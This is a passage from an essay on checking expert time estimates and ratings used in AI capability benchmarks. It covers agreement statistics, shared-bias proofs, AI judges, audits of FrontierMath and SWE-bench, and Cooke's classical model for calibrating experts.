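| Summarise a report | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is 2/4, or 0.5. For the expected disagreement, we pool the eight ratings (two 2s, four 3s and two 4s), which form 28 pairs. The ratings differ by one point in 16 pairs and by two points in 4 pairs, and squaring these differences gives 1 and 4. The expected disagreement is therefore (16 × 1 + 4 × 4)/28 = 1.14, and alpha is 1 − 0.5/1.14 = 0.56.

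That is a modest value for two people who never differ by more than one point. Alpha is this low because the tasks received such similar ratings that a one-point difference matters a lot. If the pairs of ratings had been 1 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 3, and 5 and 5, the differences would have been the same size but alpha would have been 0.90. Alpha therefore depends on how varied the items are as well as on the experts, and an index builder can raise it by adding some very easy and very hard tasks. A common rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.8 and to accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

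Expert agreement fell short of both thresholds in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the US workforce. The 52 experts were AI researchers or practitioners with experience of building AI agents. At least two of them independently rated each of 844 tasks from 104 occupations on how far current AI could automate it and how much human involvement it would need. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement.

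This was despite extra reviews that kept the standard deviation of each task's ratings at 1 or less. With two ratings, this limit allows a gap of one or two points, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. It rules out one expert rating a task 1 and another rating it 5, but it permits the small disagreements that kept alpha at 0.56 in the invented example. If Shao and colleagues calculated alpha after the reviews, the experts agreed even less before them. The average ratings may still be good enough to compare large groups of tasks, but the audit also sorts individual tasks into zones of high and low capability, and a one-point disagreement can change a borderline task's zone.

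The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(experts) + V(remainder))

V stands for variance. V(experts) is large if some experts are consistently stricter than others, and V(remainder) covers all other disagreement. This version measures absolute agreement. Some versions leave out V(experts), so an expert who always rates one point lower than the others doesn't reduce the ICC. An ICC also has a "single" form, for one expert's rating, and an "average" form, for the panel's mean rating. The average form is normally higher. A published ICC means little unless readers know which version and form was used.

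An estimated ICC can be negative, even though variances cannot. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research instructions improved AI-written analyses of lung cancer data. Two experts rated 21 analyses for overall quality on a seven-point scale without knowing which had been produced with the package. The ICC was −0.15 for a single rating and −0.36 for the average of the two.

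The calculation estimates V(items) by subtracting the variation that noise would produce from the variation between the items' average ratings. The estimate is negative when the averages vary less than we would expect from noise alone. Yao and colleagues explain that this can happen in small samples of items with similar scores. On a seven-point scale, the experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the 0.39-point advantage of the analyses that used the package over those that didn't. The researchers who ran the study work for the company behind the package, and they treat the result as exploratory.

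### Asking the same expert twice

*Repeatability* is how closely an expert's answers match when they are asked the same question twice. In a repeatability test, nothing relevant changes between the two answers, so any difference is noise. A second Delphi round doesn't measure repeatability, because experts have received new information and should revise their answers if it is convincing.

Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen ran such a test in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. They selected seven software professionals from an earlier experiment in which 20 had estimated programming tasks and then completed them. Three of the seven had been among the accurate estimators, three among the inaccurate ones, and one was in between. All seven estimated work on the same web-based system in three half-day sessions about a month apart, with 20 tasks in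 each. Six tasks appeared twice, hidden among the others, which gave 42 pairs of estimates.

The larger estimate in each pair was higher than the smaller by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. The gap was more than 25% in 28 of the 42 pairs, and every participant changed at least one estimate by a factor of two or more. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, which on its own might suggest that the estimates were fairly consistent. Adding up each person's six estimates reduced the inconsistency from 50% to 36%, because some of the errors cancelled out.

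The study is inconclusive on long tasks, which matter most for a capability index. Grimstad and Jørgensen report more inconsistency where both estimates exceeded eight hours, with an average gap of 93% compared with 68% for the rest. But in their published table of estimates, the eight such pairs have a smaller average gap (65%) than the other 34 (73%). Eight pairs are too few to show whether estimates of long tasks are less consistent.

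We can also use the table to compare a person's inconsistency with the disagreement between people. On a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equal errors, one person's repeated estimates typically scatter by a factor of about 1.5, and different people's estimates of the same task by a factor of about 1.95. Roughly two fifths of the variance between people therefore comes from their own inconsistency. Some of the rest may not be error, because each participant estimated how long the task would take them personally, and programmers work at different speeds.

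If only two estimates can be collected per task, asking the same expert twice would reduce the typical scatter from a factor of 1.95 to about 1.8, whereas asking two experts would reduce it to about 1.6. It's still worth repeating a few items, say one in ten after a month, to learn how much of the disagreement on a panel is noise within each expert. Better instructions may reduce the disagreement between experts, but they probably won't stop an expert from answering 8 hours in one month and 25 in another for the same task, as one participant did.

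### Averaging estimates of time

Expert estimates of working time, like measured times, tend to vary by factors, so the geometric mean suits both. If a task takes 4 hours and two experts guess 2 and 8, each is off by a factor of 2. The arithmetic mean of their guesses is 5 hours, but the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours, because the two errors cancel. The geometric mean also fits the time horizon formula, which uses the logarithm of task length, because averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting back gives their geometric mean.

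Grimstad and Jørgensen's data show how much difference this can make. For one of the repeated tasks, the seven first estimates were 6, 7, 7, 10, 16, 40 and 80 hours. Their arithmetic mean is 23.7 hours and their geometric mean is 14.7. The participant who estimated 80 hours later estimated 30 for the same task. Replacing the 80 with 30 lowers the arithmetic mean by 30%, to 16.6 hours, and the geometric mean by 13%, to 12.8.

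The median would have stayed at 10 hours. It is a sensible choice for larger panels, but with three experts it is just one person's answer. The arithmetic mean is appropriate for a budget, since a manager has to pay for the total hours.

### What high agreement establishes

High agreement is evidence that the experts understood the question the same way and could tell the items apart. It also suggests that a similar panel would give similar answers. On a logarithmic scale, the seven professionals' first estimates have an ICC of 0.59 for a single person and 0.91 for the average of all seven. So their average separates long tasks from short ones quite well, even though any one person's estimates are unreliable.

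If all the estimates were twice as long, neither value would change. Doubling every estimate adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the differences between tasks and between people unchanged. Repeatability has the same limitation. As Grimstad and Jørgensen note, someone who answers "10 hours" to every question is perfectly consistent. One of their seven participants had the lowest median inconsistency, at 11%, but a median error of 81% in the earlier experiment, where the researchers knew how long the work had taken.

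Low agreement between ratings doesn't prove error. The OECD's four mathematics specialists gave different ratings even though they agreed about what AI could do. High agreement may arise because the experts have read the same results, whether or not their ratings are right. Baret and colleagues found that experts tended to base their ratings on the benchmark results they knew. If those results overstate what AI can do, the whole panel may be too optimistic.

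## Why automated checks miss a bias that experts share

An *automated check* is a test that software runs on the data without any new measurements. These checks take little effort and catch many mistakes, but they can't find an error that all the experts make in the same direction. For example, if every estimate doubled, agreement and repeatability would stay the same. A short proof extends this result to any check that uses only the experts' judgments.

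### A shift that leaves the data unchanged

On a logarithmic scale, factors become sums, so an expert's estimate of a task's length has four parts:

y_ij = T_i + B + b_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is the logarithm of expert j's estimate for task i, and T_i is the logarithm of the task's true length. B is the shared bias, b_j is expert j's tendency to answer higher or lower than colleagues, and e_ij is the noise in that judgment. The b_j average to zero because any tendency the experts share is included in B.

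Now take any number k, add it to B and subtract it from every T_i:

(T_i − k) + (B + k) + b_j + e_ij = T_i + B + b_j + e_ij = y_ij

Every judgment y_ij is unchanged. A check on the judgments uses only the y_ij as input, so it must give the same result in both cases. Since k could be any number, the judgments are compatible with every possible value of B.

For example, suppose a panel's average estimates for three tasks are 2, 8 and 20 hours. If the panel is unbiased, those are the true lengths. If it doubles every length, the tasks really take 1, 4 and 10 hours, and if it halves every length, they take 4, 16 and 40 hours. The spreadsheet would be the same in all three cases. An index builder who uses the panel's averages as the task lengths assumes that the shared bias, B, is zero, usually without saying so.

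B cancels when we subtract one task's average from another's, so the panel can still establish that the second task takes four times as long as the first. It can also show which experts tend to give high answers and how noisy each expert is. But the ratios are only right if the bias is the same for every task. If the experts exaggerate long tasks more than short ones, B becomes B_i, a separate bias for each task. The same proof works with a different k for each task, so even the ratios may be wrong.

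The proof applies only to checks that use the judgments alone. A single anchor item can reveal the shared bias. If people complete the second task in 4 hours under timed conditions, the panel's estimate of 8 hours must be too high by a factor of 2, apart from noise.

### More experts narrow the interval around the wrong value

Suppose a panel overestimates how long a task takes by a factor of 2, so B is 0.69 in natural logarithms. Suppose also that individual answers scatter widely around the doubled value, with a standard deviation of 1.05, or a factor of 2.9. That is close to the error implied by METR's comparison of its estimates with measured times.

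With 25 experts, the standard error of the average is 1.05/√25 = 0.21, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.21 = 0.41 to either side. The interval typically runs from 0.69 − 0.41 = 0.28 to 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10, which converts back from logarithms to 1.3 to 3.0 times the true value. If the task takes 4 hours, the panel would report about 8 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 12.1 hours, which excludes the true value of 4.

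A larger panel makes this worse:

| Number of experts | Typical 95% interval, as a multiple of the truth | Share of such panels whose interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 to 5.0 | 69% |
| 25 | 1.3 to 3.0 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.6 to 2.5 | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 | Practically none |

With nine or more experts, the typical interval no longer includes the true value. The interval is calculated correctly, but it describes where the average of a very large panel of similar experts would lie, and that average is 8 hours. Anyone who publishes such an interval should therefore say that it accounts only for noise. Otherwise readers will take the narrow interval from 1,000 experts as a sign that the number is right, even though it is the interval most likely to exclude the true value.

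### Why the time-horizon curve fits just as well

The models' results may not reveal a bias that the experts share. METR's index compares task lengths with which tasks the models pass, and there is no reason to expect the models to make the same mistakes as the experts. But the curve can still fit well despite a large class of errors in the task lengths.

In its formula, a model's chance of success depends only on b(log h − log t), where t is the task's length, h the model's 50% horizon and b the slope. (This b is unrelated to the experts' b_j.) Suppose the labels distort every task's length in the same way, so that log t becomes a + c log t, with c greater than zero. Adding a multiplies every length by the same factor. If c is above 1, the exaggeration grows with the length of the task.

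Now replace log h with a + c log h and b with b/c. The part of the formula that determines p becomes

(b/c) × [(a + c log h) − (a + c log t)] = (b/c) × c × (log h − log t) = b(log h − log t)

The a's and c's cancel, so every model's predicted success rate on every task is unchanged. The curve that best fitted the correct lengths therefore has an exact counterpart that fits the distorted lengths equally well but gives a different horizon.

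Take the earlier model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. In the last column below, a is 0, c is 1.1 and the unit is the minute:

| | Correct labels | Every label doubled | Stretched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute task | 15 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| 1-hour task | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h 30 min |
| 4-hour task | 4 h | 8 h | 6 h 55 min |
| Fitted horizon | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h 30 min |
| Fitted slope | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
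| Predicted success on the three tasks | 77%, 50%, 23% | 77%, 50%, 23% | 77%, 50%, 23% |

*Cross-validation* doesn't reveal the bias either. An analyst fits the curve to some of the tasks and tests how well it predicts results on the rest, which is a good way to check whether the curve is too flexible. But the held-out tasks have the same distorted labels as the others, so the predictions and the cross-validation score are the same as they would be with undistorted labels. The fitted slope does change if c isn't 1, but a slope of 0.55 would only look suspicious to someone who already knew it should be 0.60.

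The equality is exact for a plain curve fit. An extra term that flattens the curves, like the one METR removed in March 2026, would make the two fits differ slightly, but the correct labels would not necessarily fit better.

Some distortions do change the fit. If experts are accurate up to an hour but double every longer time, the labels have a jump that no choice of a and c can reproduce, and the curve will fit less well. An analyst who noticed the poor fit would still have to find out whether the labels are wrong or success doesn't follow this S-shaped curve. METR chose the curve because it is simple and fits reasonably well, and models need not follow it.

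### When only the estimated tasks are biased

In practice, METR estimates the lengths of about 66 of its 228 tasks and measures the rest. If the experts' estimates were all double the true lengths and the measured lengths were right, the two groups would no longer fit the same curve. The model with the one-hour horizon would pass 23% of the 4-hour tasks labelled as 8 hours, rather than the 14% predicted for 8-hour tasks. This difference would be detectable with enough tasks and models.

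An analyst could look for it by adding a term to the curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t + dE)))

E is 1 for a task whose length was estimated and 0 for a task whose length was measured. With base-2 logarithms, a fitted d of 1 means that models perform on the estimated tasks as if those tasks were half as long as labelled. This test is worth running and is easy to do with METR's public data.

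Unfortunately, a bias in the labels isn't the only possible cause. Tasks that take people equally long may be easier or harder for AI, for instance because one consists of routine coding and the other requires guessing what a client wants. Let u be the extra difficulty that the estimated tasks have for AI, in the same logarithmic units. Then

d = B − u

Adding k to both B and u leaves d unchanged, so the models' results can't separate B from u. A d of 1 may mean that the experts doubled the lengths (B = 1, u = 0) or that the lengths are right and the tasks are unusually easy for AI (B = 0, u = −1). A d of 0 doesn't prove that the lengths are accurate, because the experts may have doubled the lengths of tasks that are unusually hard for AI (B = 1, u = 1). The two effects would then cancel, and all 228 tasks would fit one curve.

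Tasks with estimated lengths probably differ from those with measured lengths. For some of the estimated tasks, every skilled person who tried failed, so these tasks aren't a random selection. The estimates are also concentrated among the longest tasks, so an analyst would have few measured tasks of similar length for comparison and would have to rely on the curve to predict results at those lengths. If no model has ever passed a task, an analyst can hardly tell from its results whether it is 16 or 30 hours long.

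Kwa and colleagues had outside evidence for doubting the annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, because they knew how long their contractors had needed for easy issues. The unusually fast trend alone could have reflected a real feature of that kind of work.

### What each check can find

The table lists six common kinds of checks on expert data and the result each would give if every expert suddenly doubled every estimate.

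| Check | What the software does | A mistake it catches | Result if all estimates double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Tests whether each entry is a number with a unit | "8" with no unit, or an empty cell | Passes |
| Range | Compares each entry with fixed limits | Minus 3 hours, or 4,000 hours | Passes, unless an entry crosses a limit |
| Outlier | Compares each estimate with the others for the same task | 80 hours typed instead of 8 | Flags the same entries as before |
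| Agreement | Calculates a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha | A question that experts read in different ways | Same value |
| Model fit | Compares models' results with those the labels predict | A "10-minute" task that strong models always fail | Same fit |
| AI judge | Has a language model review each estimate and the reasons for it | A forgotten step, or reasons that contradict the number | Passes, if the judge learned from the same experts |

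All six checks are worth running. A misplaced zero in the estimate for one long task can do more damage than a modest shared bias, and software will catch it quickly. The entry for outliers assumes that the check works on ratios or logarithms. If the check used a fixed limit in hours, doubling every estimate would double the gaps between them and trigger a few more warnings, but none would reveal the shared error.

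Outlier checks can also do harm. Suppose five experts estimate how long a task takes, and they answer 4, 7, 8, 8 and 9 hours. The task actually takes 4 hours, and the geometric mean of their answers is 6.9. A program that deletes the most unusual answer will remove the 4, the only correct one, and the mean will rise to 8.0. The remaining answers will agree more closely, so the data will look better even though the error has grown. An unusual answer should lead to a conversation with the expert who gave it, who may know something the others don't.

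Automated checks work best when the records contain the answer. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that forecast time series, such as a week of service requests to New York City. An agent can look up weather or events, make a forecast and revise it. *CastWorld* then uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to check, for example, whether a source the agent cited exists and whether a revision moved the forecast in the direction the agent had declared.

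To test these rules, three experts answered 400 yes-or-no questions about 200 excerpts from the agents' records without seeing the automated verdicts. They gave a unanimous yes or no to 394 questions, and the rules matched them on 389 of those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as alpha does, was 0.951.

That is an excellent result for this kind of question, though slightly less informative than it looks. Four of the eight checks included no violations, so their 200 matches, out of 389 in total, don't show whether the rules would catch one. The checks on the scope of evidence and on revisions did include violations, and the rules made no mistakes in either. The weakest check, on whether a request for information fell within a need the agent had declared, matched the experts on 39 of 44 questions, with a kappa of only 0.257. Even these errors came from a difference over what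 the question meant. The experts had judged the request itself, while the rule could also reject it because it belonged to a batch of actions that failed.

Pan and colleagues verified observable scope and numerical consistency. Someone who maintains a capability index can automate the equivalent checks. Software can confirm that every "measured" time has a timed session behind it, recalculate each geometric mean from the individual answers and list every value that changed since the last release. But if nobody has timed a task, the records don't contain the information needed to check whether it takes people 4 hours or 8.

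### AI judges tuned to expert labels

An AI judge can assess the content of an estimate, not just its form. But developers usually test the judge by comparing it with experts and adjust it until it gives the same answers, so it may miss a bias those experts share.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe this process for a system they developed to grade how AI models report the news. They first interviewed senior experts and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of model answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The developers kept the standards fixed and repeatedly revised only the AI judge, concentrating on the standards where it agreed least with the experts. They stopped when agreement no longer improved or had reached the level among the experts themselves.

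On items held back for testing, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.81 for sorting sources into six types, 0.97 for identifying state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive labels that match the experts' labels with the share of the experts' positive labels that the judge finds, and 1 means full agreement.

The tuning made a large difference. Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write their own grading rules without access to the expert labels. In detecting problematic sources, the tuned judge agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. It did less well at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37, but it still did better than both agents. This is good evidence that a model needs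 expert guidance to imitate experts, but it can't show that the experts are right, because the judge was both tuned to match their labels and scored against them.

The earlier formula shows what happens when the labels have a shared bias. Suppose a judge outputs g for a task whose true log length is T. The expert's label is T + B plus noise with variance s². The average squared difference between judge and label is

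(g − T − B)² + s²

This is smallest when g = T + B, meaning the judge doubles the length just as the experts do. With the numbers from the panel example, a judge that reproduces the doubling scores 1.05² = 1.10, all of it from noise, while a judge that always gives the true length scores 0.69² + 1.10 = 1.58. Lower is better, so a developer would choose the biased judge, or adjust the accurate one to lower its score and make it biased too. Categorical labels have the same problem. If the experts had put an outlet in the wrong category, a judge that classified it correctly would lose points.

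Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and want to test whether another panel would produce different labels. This test would be useful because a disagreement would show that at least one panel is wrong. But if both panels learned from the same sources, their agreement would not settle whether the labels are correct.

Statistical correction has the same limit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the share of answers that an imperfect judge will accept:

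p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

θ is the share of answers that really are correct, q₁ is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. With human labels for a sample, an analyst can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, treats the human labels as correct. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50% of questions correctly, but the experts also accept a fifth of its wrong answers, so it scores 60% by their labels. Measured against those labels, the AI judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so it accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the answers. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 60%, which removes the judge's own error but leaves the experts' 10-point overestimate.

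A correction can go badly wrong even when the labels are correct. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen because they were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 and 22 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. A different method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the real gap.

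Comparing the judge's error rates on the two models would have given a warning in this case, because the rates differed so clearly. But that comparison requires labelled answers from both models, and it is only as reliable as the labels. Fiedler could identify the wrong estimates because the benchmark has an answer key.

### Three audits of expert-made tests

People write the answer keys and tests used to score models. If these contain mistakes, every model faces the same ones, so a faulty test can lower all the scores together, much as a shared bias can. In 2026, audits found many faults in three well-known benchmarks whose makers or users had already worked to ensure quality.

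FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians and ranging from undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), of which Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The most difficult tier was no worse than the rest, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

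Epoch AI doesn't explain why the original vetting missed so much, but a plausible reason is that solving all 350 problems again from scratch would have required an enormous amount of specialist time. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who instead reads through the author's solution may accept the same wrong step. The grading software couldn't catch these errors because it only compares a model's answer with the key. When the key is wrong, the software marks a correct answer as wrong even though it is working as designed.

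Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. The source is a marketing blog, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is what one would expect if the mistakes affected most models alike. The mistakes may have made little difference to people who used FrontierMath to choose between models, but people who used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do got too low an estimate.

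**SWE-bench Verified** was already a cleaned-up benchmark. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in open-source code, and it succeeds if its solution passes the tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They rejected 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. The same developers also estimated how long each fix would take, and Kwa and colleagues later used those estimates.

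By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives Epoch's earlier estimate of the error rate as 5–10%.

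Most of the faults were in the tests. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so an engineer who solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail. In another, the tests cover all three problems that the original fix dealt with, but the description mentions only one.

The developers who screened the tasks in 2024 had to imagine which other valid solutions a test might reject, and they weren't necessarily familiar with the code beforehand. They may have shared a bias, but ordinary oversight could produce the same numbers. They had rejected about 1,160 tasks. Suppose that nearly all of these were faulty and that each developer independently overlooked 40% of faults. All three developers reviewing a task would then overlook 0.4³, or 6.4%, which is about 80 of 1,240 faulty tasks. OpenAI found 82. The total therefore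 doesn't show whether the developers missed faults independently or all found the same kinds of fault hard to imagine. A few more reviewers per task would have caught most of the missed faults in the first case, but far fewer in the second.

The models' failures helped identify which tasks to inspect, but they don't reliably show which tasks are sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A check that accepts a task as fair if any model has solved it would have accepted all 31.

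In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark developed by Scale AI. OpenAI had searched SWE-bench Pro for signs that models had memorised the solutions, and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. The search was a sensible check for memorisation, but it couldn't show whether the scoring was fair. OpenAI later published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too. By then, frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

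In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in the same post, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July.

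OpenAI attributes the faults to how such tasks are created. Developers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never reads, so the tests may reject any other solution. Other tests cover too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it for only 4.1%. People reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many faults remain among the other 445, and the 30% is better read as a rough estimate.

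AI played a part in all three audits, which is consistent with the proof because the reviewers had more than the original experts' verdicts. They could rework a mathematical argument or compare a test with the description it was supposed to match, so anyone with enough time and skill had what they needed to find the mistake. Estimates of task length can't be fully checked this way. An AI reviewer can point out that the expert forgot a step, but it can't learn how long the task takes a person by doing the task itself, so someone has to time people doing it.

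## Calibrating experts against known answers

Anchor items, whose true values the testers know and the expert does not, can reveal a bias that a panel's own estimates hide. In an invented example, an index builder asks five experts to estimate dozens of tasks and hides among them five that people have already completed under timed conditions:

| Anchor task | Measured time | Panel's estimate | Ratio |
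|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 h | 3 h | 1.5 |
| B | 2 h | 4 h | 2 |
| C | 4 h | 9 h | 2.25 |
| D | 5 h | 10 h | 2 |
| E | 8 h | 24 h | 3 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 2.1, with a 95% interval, calculated from their logarithms, of 1.5 to 2.9. The interval excludes 1, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The builder should then calculate the same ratio for each expert. If all five ratios are near 2, the experts share the bias. If one expert's ratio is 15 and the others' are 1.3, the panel's ratio is still 2.1, but most of the bias comes from that one expert.

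The ratio is 3 for the longest task and 1.5 for one of the shortest, but five tasks are too few to show whether the error grows with length. If it does, dividing all the other estimates by 2.1 would correct too little for long tasks, such as one estimated at 40 hours.

### Choosing the anchors

The expert must not know the answer. This is hard to ensure in AI, because METR publishes its task times and developers publish benchmark scores as soon as they have them. Unpublished timings are safer, as are results that will only appear after the experts have answered. Once the experts have seen an anchor's true value, the builder can't use that anchor with them again.

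Anchors should also come from the experts' own field and ask for the same kind of quantity as the real questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. The organisers told 48 experts that US inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and asked how many contained salmonella. Hardly anyone would know the answer (200) by heart, but someone who understands contamination can reason towards it. A question about the length of the Danube would test whether experts give ranges that reflect their uncertainty, but it wouldn't reveal whether they misjudge how long programmers take to finish a task.

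Similar difficulty is the hardest condition to meet, because the tasks that most need an estimate are often ones nobody has finished. An index builder should at least include the longest timed tasks available, and not fill the set with half-hour tasks just because they are quick to time.

Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the experiment that would answer the real question if money were no object. For a task estimate, this might mean hiring nine engineers and waiting until they all finish. Such a description often brings to mind measurements that somebody has already made but not published. A software company's time logs might be one source, provided they record who did the work and how familiar that person was with the code. (How many anchors an index needs depends on the size of the error it has to detect, which is a matter for the section on regression tests.)

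### Scoring an expert's ranges

Roger Cooke's *classical model* uses anchors to score experts, then weights each expert by their score. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes it as the best-known method of its kind and fairly demanding to carry out. The definitions below follow Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

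For each question, the expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 2, 4 and 9 hours thinks there is a 5% chance that the true time is below 2 hours, a 50% chance that it is below 4, and a 95% chance that it is below 9. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst then counts how many of the N true values fell into each bin and divides by N to get the shares s₁ to s₄. The gap between these shares and the stated probabilities is

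2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty bin adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the items are independent, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as the value observed. A score near 0 means that the expert's ranges are hard to reconcile with the true values.

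Suppose that N = 10 and the true values fall 0, 3, 3 and 4 in the four bins. Four of the ten answers lie above the expert's 95% quantile, where we would expect one in twenty. The calculation is

20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05)] = 20 × 0.588 = 11.8

and the score is about 0.008. If the true values instead fall 1, 4, 4 and 1, it becomes

20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × 0.044 = 0.89

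and the score is about 0.83.

The chi-square approximation is rough with so few items. An exact calculation from the probabilities of all possible results gives 0.007 for the first pattern, which is close to the approximation, but exactly 1 for the second. No split of ten true values comes closer to the stated probabilities than 1, 4, 4 and 1, so even a perfect expert can't score above 0.83. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, shows that the distortion is larger with five items. A perfect expert should score below 0.17 about 17% of the time, but the actual cut-off for the lowest 17% of scores is 0.394. Scores are therefore best used to compare experts who answered the same items.

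With only ten items, an expert's score also depends a lot on luck. Cooke considers an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of beating a perfectly calibrated colleague.

### The calibration score and shared bias

The calibration score doesn't show whether an expert tends to overestimate or underestimate. An expert whose four bins, from lowest to highest, contain 4, 3, 3 and 0 true values gets the same 0.008 as one with 0, 3, 3 and 4, although the first overestimates and the second underestimates. Anyone looking for a shared bias should therefore keep the bin counts as well as the scores.

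Wide ranges can also hide a shared bias. Suppose the members of the earlier panel, who double every length and scatter by a factor of 2.9, each give ranges wide enough to cover the scatter. For a typical member, ten true values would fall roughly 2, 6, 2 and 0 in the four bins, which gives an unremarkable score of 0.12. But eight of the ten true values are below the expert's median, and if the same happens to everyone on the panel, the bias is much easier to see. Comparing the panel's average estimates with the measured times, as in the table of five anchors, is more sensitive because it uses the size of each error and averages out much of the individual noise.

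Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", because engineers tend to take "calibration" to mean that the analyst adjusts the experts' answers, as they would adjust a faulty gauge. The classical model changes only the weight each expert gets, not the answers. If every expert's length estimates are twice the true values, any weighted combination of them will be too. An index builder who finds a shared bias has to correct it separately or report it alongside the estimates.

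### Information and weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The *information score* measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution shared by all experts. Times vary multiplicatively, so the natural background for them spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of time.

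Suppose that the experts' quantiles and the true value for one task lie between 1 and 16 hours. The usual rule extends this range by 10% at each end, here on the logarithmic scale, to about 45 minutes and 21 hours. If rᵢ is the share of the extended range that falls in an expert's bin i, the information score for the task is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

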